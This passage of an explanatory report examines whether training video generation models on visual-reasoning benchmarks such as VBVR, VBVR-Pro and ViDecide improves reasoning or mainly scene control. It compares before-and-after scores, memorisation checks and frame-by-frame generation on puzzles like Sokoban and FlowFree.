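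The team also point to a persistent 15-point gap between the in-domain and out-of-domain scores. Wan2.2 already scored 8 points lower on the out-of-domain tasks before the training, so the training accounts for only about half of the gap.

The team attributes the plateau to the architecture of current video models. However, the study varied only the amount of data, and the small number of trainable weights may also have set the limit. LTX-2.3 levelled off in the same way, but the team trained it by the same method.

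The out-of-domain score also depends on how much the held-out task types differ from those used in training. VBVR includes four tasks about choosing the next figure in a series of sizes (growing, shrinking and two alternating patterns). Holding out one of these while training on the others would be a weak test of generalisation.

### The trained models on realistic scenes

He et al. tested three models trained on VBVR on the realistic scenes of VGI-Bench. They grouped the VGI-Bench tasks by how closely they resemble VBVR's training tasks. Overlapping tasks, such as the maze, have the same goal and structure as a training task but look different. Partly overlapping tasks share some of the structure or need similar actions. The rest, such as tasks that require imagining a 3D object, have no clear counterpart among the training tasks.

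| Base model | Overlapping, before → after | Partly overlapping, before → after | Not overlapping, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

A model trained on drawn mazes also got better at steering a toy car between wooden walls, so it learned something about the task itself. Familiarity with VBVR's plain drawings cannot explain the scores in the first column, because the pictures in this test look nothing like those drawings.

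The gains are much smaller on tasks that do not overlap with the training data. Wan2.2 gained 40.5 points on overlapping tasks and 6.2 on non-overlapping ones, where Wan2.1 lost 3.6 points. The non-overlapping tasks differ from the training data in both type and appearance, which makes them a harder test than VBVR's own out-of-domain set. He and colleagues found exceptions in both groups, as some overlapping tasks did not improve and some non-overlapping ones did.

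The effect also varied by skill. Wan2.2's score on planning tasks rose from 10.4 to 44.1, while its score on tasks with a strong temporal element fell from 37.0 to 25.8. Only three of the 27 tasks are labeled temporal, which means about 45 videos per model, so chance may explain some of the fall. Training may also have made the model less likely to change the scene, since its score for the amount of motion on VBench, a picture-quality benchmark, fell from 0.53 to 0.41.

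### Better control or better reasoning

The VBVR paper summarizes its qualitative findings as "controllability before reasoning". A model that keeps redrawing the scene cannot show a valid solution, so it first has to learn to leave most of the picture unchanged. One out-of-domain task is to delete a marked symbol from a row. Sora 2 deleted the symbol but then rearranged the others, while the trained Wan2.2 deleted it and changed nothing else. The mark already shows which symbol to delete, so the task requires little reasoning and the improvement is in control.

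VGI-Bench's separate completion and rubric scores help to tell the two kinds of improvement apart.

| Wan2.2 on VGI-Bench | Completion, before → after | Rubric score, before → after | Fully correct videos, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured puzzles | 15.2 → 61.0 | 56.3 → 79.5 | 1.0% → 17.1% |
| Tasks about changes over time | 48.1 → 42.4 | 58.2 → 68.6 | 2.9% → 5.7% |
| All tasks | 32.8 → 52.1 | 59.8 → 73.3 | 2.3% → 11.0% |

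On tasks about changes over time, the trained model broke fewer rules but made less progress. On a knot-untying task, its rubric score rose from 0.02 to 0.34 while its success rate hardly changed. In both cases, training seems to have improved the model's control but not its problem-solving.

On structured puzzles, which include the maze, however, completion quadrupled. The trained model got 17.1% of these videos fully right, more than the benchmark's overall leader, Seedance 2.0 (11.4%). Better control alone could produce part of this gain too, since a car that no longer vanishes or duplicates itself is more likely to reach the goal.

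### More varied training

Xu and colleagues trained nine image and video models on VBVR-Pro, which has training examples for 250 task types. The average gain was 0.401 in-domain and 0.179 out-of-domain. The out-of-domain gain was 45% of the in-domain gain, compared with 81% in the VBVR study. VBVR-Pro's stricter scoring may explain some of the difference, because it gives less credit to videos that keep the scene intact but fail the task.

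They also compared Wan2.2 after each kind of training on seven outside benchmarks, four of which appear here.

| Benchmark | Wan2.2 | After VBVR training | After VBVR-Pro training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ReasonBench | 10.2 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| RULER-Bench | 57.9 | 56.3 | 67.0 |
| MME-CoF-Pro | 24.8 | 34.1 | 48.4 |
| VideoThinkBench (short version) | 25.7 | 30.7 | 52.9 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the variety of training tasks matters more than the number of examples. The results fit that conclusion, but the two training sets also differ in the number of examples, the visual detail and the wording of the prompts. A cleaner test would keep the number of examples fixed and vary only the number of task types.

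To check for memorisation, they searched the training set for the examples most similar to selected test items and found none that looked alike. That makes copying unlikely, but the search compared pictures and instructions, so it could miss examples that share a structure but look different. VBVR training helped with photographed mazes, for instance, even though they look nothing like drawn ones.

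In another experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the task description from the prompts given to SenseNova-U1, which answers with a series of pictures and text. They left only general instructions about the output. The trained model's score on in-domain tasks fell from 0.820 to 0.435, so it kept about half of its score without being told what to do. Some of that remaining score may be partial credit, but the model had probably learned what to do with certain kinds of picture.

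Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and flipping or rotating the picture lowered the overall score only from 0.638 to 0.613, so the model was not repeating stored answers. However, these changes only produce new instances of the same types of task, such as a flipped maze, so the results don't show whether the model can handle new types.

### Long puzzles and the order of frames

*ViDecide*, from November 2026, tests two of these trained models on six planning tasks from the VBVR suite, including sliding puzzles and Sokoban, in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. The VBVR-trained Wan2.2 solved 11.3% of the puzzles. A smaller Wan2.2 trained on VBVR-Pro solved 7.7%, despite additional reinforcement learning with rule-based scorers as the reward. These figures come from relaxed scoring, which accepts detours and minor errors. Neither model solved any puzzle in three other sets.

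At least two things explain the contrast with the VBVR-trained model's 0.685 on VBVR-Bench. VBVR-Bench gives partial credit. Most VBVR tasks also require only one rule, whereas a sliding puzzle in the planning set takes 7 to 15 moves that each depend on the last.

*ViDecide* trained the smaller Wan2.2, which denoises all its frames together, directly on the planning tasks, with 5,000 examples of each. The model still failed most of them, solving 22.3% under strict scoring.

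They then trained the same model on the same examples to generate a video one short segment at a time. The model finishes each segment before starting the next and uses all the finished frames as input, so each move starts from a settled position. It also learns to end its video with a red-bordered frame, so it can stop when the puzzle is done. The table shows the share of videos that reach the goal without breaking a rule.

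| How the model generates the video | FlowFree | Sokoban | Six planning tasks | Robot moving blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames together | 1.1% | 50.8% | 22.3% | 42.6% |
| In order at first, then all together | 68.1% | 75.7% | 64.5% | 62.9% |
| In order, 32 frames at a time | 28.5% | 75.0% | 57.8% | 73.9% |
| In order, 4 frames at a time | 77.9% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 70.1% |

In FlowFree, the task is to connect coloured points with lines until the lines fill a grid. The second row shows S2PD, an earlier method that partly denoises the frames one after another and then finishes them together at a fixed length. S2PD cannot stop early, so its large lead over the first row suggests that the order of generation matters more than the ability to stop.

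On Sokoban, the model that denoised all frames together reached the goal state in 98.2% of its videos but obeyed the rules throughout in only 50.8%. Boxes vanished and reappeared, or the character duplicated itself. The model that denoised four frames at a time reached the goal state in 83.5% of its videos and obeyed the rules throughout in 83.0%. Scoring only the last frame would have hidden this difference in how often the models obeyed the rules.

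Testing only on mazes would have shown little difference between the methods. After training on 9,500 mazes, every method solved more than 98% of new ones, including the method that denoises all frames together. Moving through a maze does not change it, so the whole route can be found from the first frame, whereas in Sokoban every push changes which moves are possible next.

These scores are in-domain because the team trained a separate model for each benchmark and tested it on the same kinds of puzzle. In the original split of the planning tasks, 45% of the Tower of Hanoi test layouts also appeared in the training set when colours were ignored, so the team built new test sets without such repeats.

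The tests also included larger puzzles than any in training. After training on Sokoban puzzles with at most three boxes, the model that generated four frames at a time solved 51% of puzzles with four boxes, and the model that denoised all frames together solved none. On 9×9 FlowFree boards, the figures were 32% and 0%. New layouts were harder. When the blocks task used an unfamiliar arrangement of places, the model that generated 32 frames at a time solved 36%, and the model that denoised all frames together solved 14%. Generating frames in order helped the model apply the rules for longer, but this is still far from solving an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

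### Separating the sources of a gain

A higher score after training can come from several sources, and different experiments isolate them.

| Possible source of the gain | Experiment that tests for it | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the visual format | The same task in a new visual style | Wan2.2 gained 40.5 points on realistic versions of its training tasks, so format is not the whole explanation |
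| Better control of the scene | Separate scores for progress and rule-breaking | On tasks about changes over time, Wan2.2 broke fewer rules but made less progress |
| Applying known rules for longer | Larger puzzles than any in training | Models that generated frames in order solved some, while models that denoised all frames together solved almost none |
| Reasoning that transfers to new tasks | New task types in a new visual style | Small gains for Wan2.2 and LTX-2.3, and a loss for Wan2.1 |

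Even the last experiment does not fully separate reasoning from control, because a steadier scene also raises scores on new tasks. Researchers could separate the two by running the drawn-route control before and after training.

In an invented example with 50 mazes, an untrained model follows a drawn route in 20 and solves 5 of those 20 without help. After training, it follows the route in 40 and solves 10 of those without help. Its score has doubled, but it still finds the route in a quarter of the mazes where it can follow one, so the whole gain comes from control, meaning the ability to follow a given route. If it still followed 20 routes but solved 10 of those mazes without help, the gain would come from finding the route. Running the same comparison on a puzzle type that was not in the training would show whether that gain transfers.
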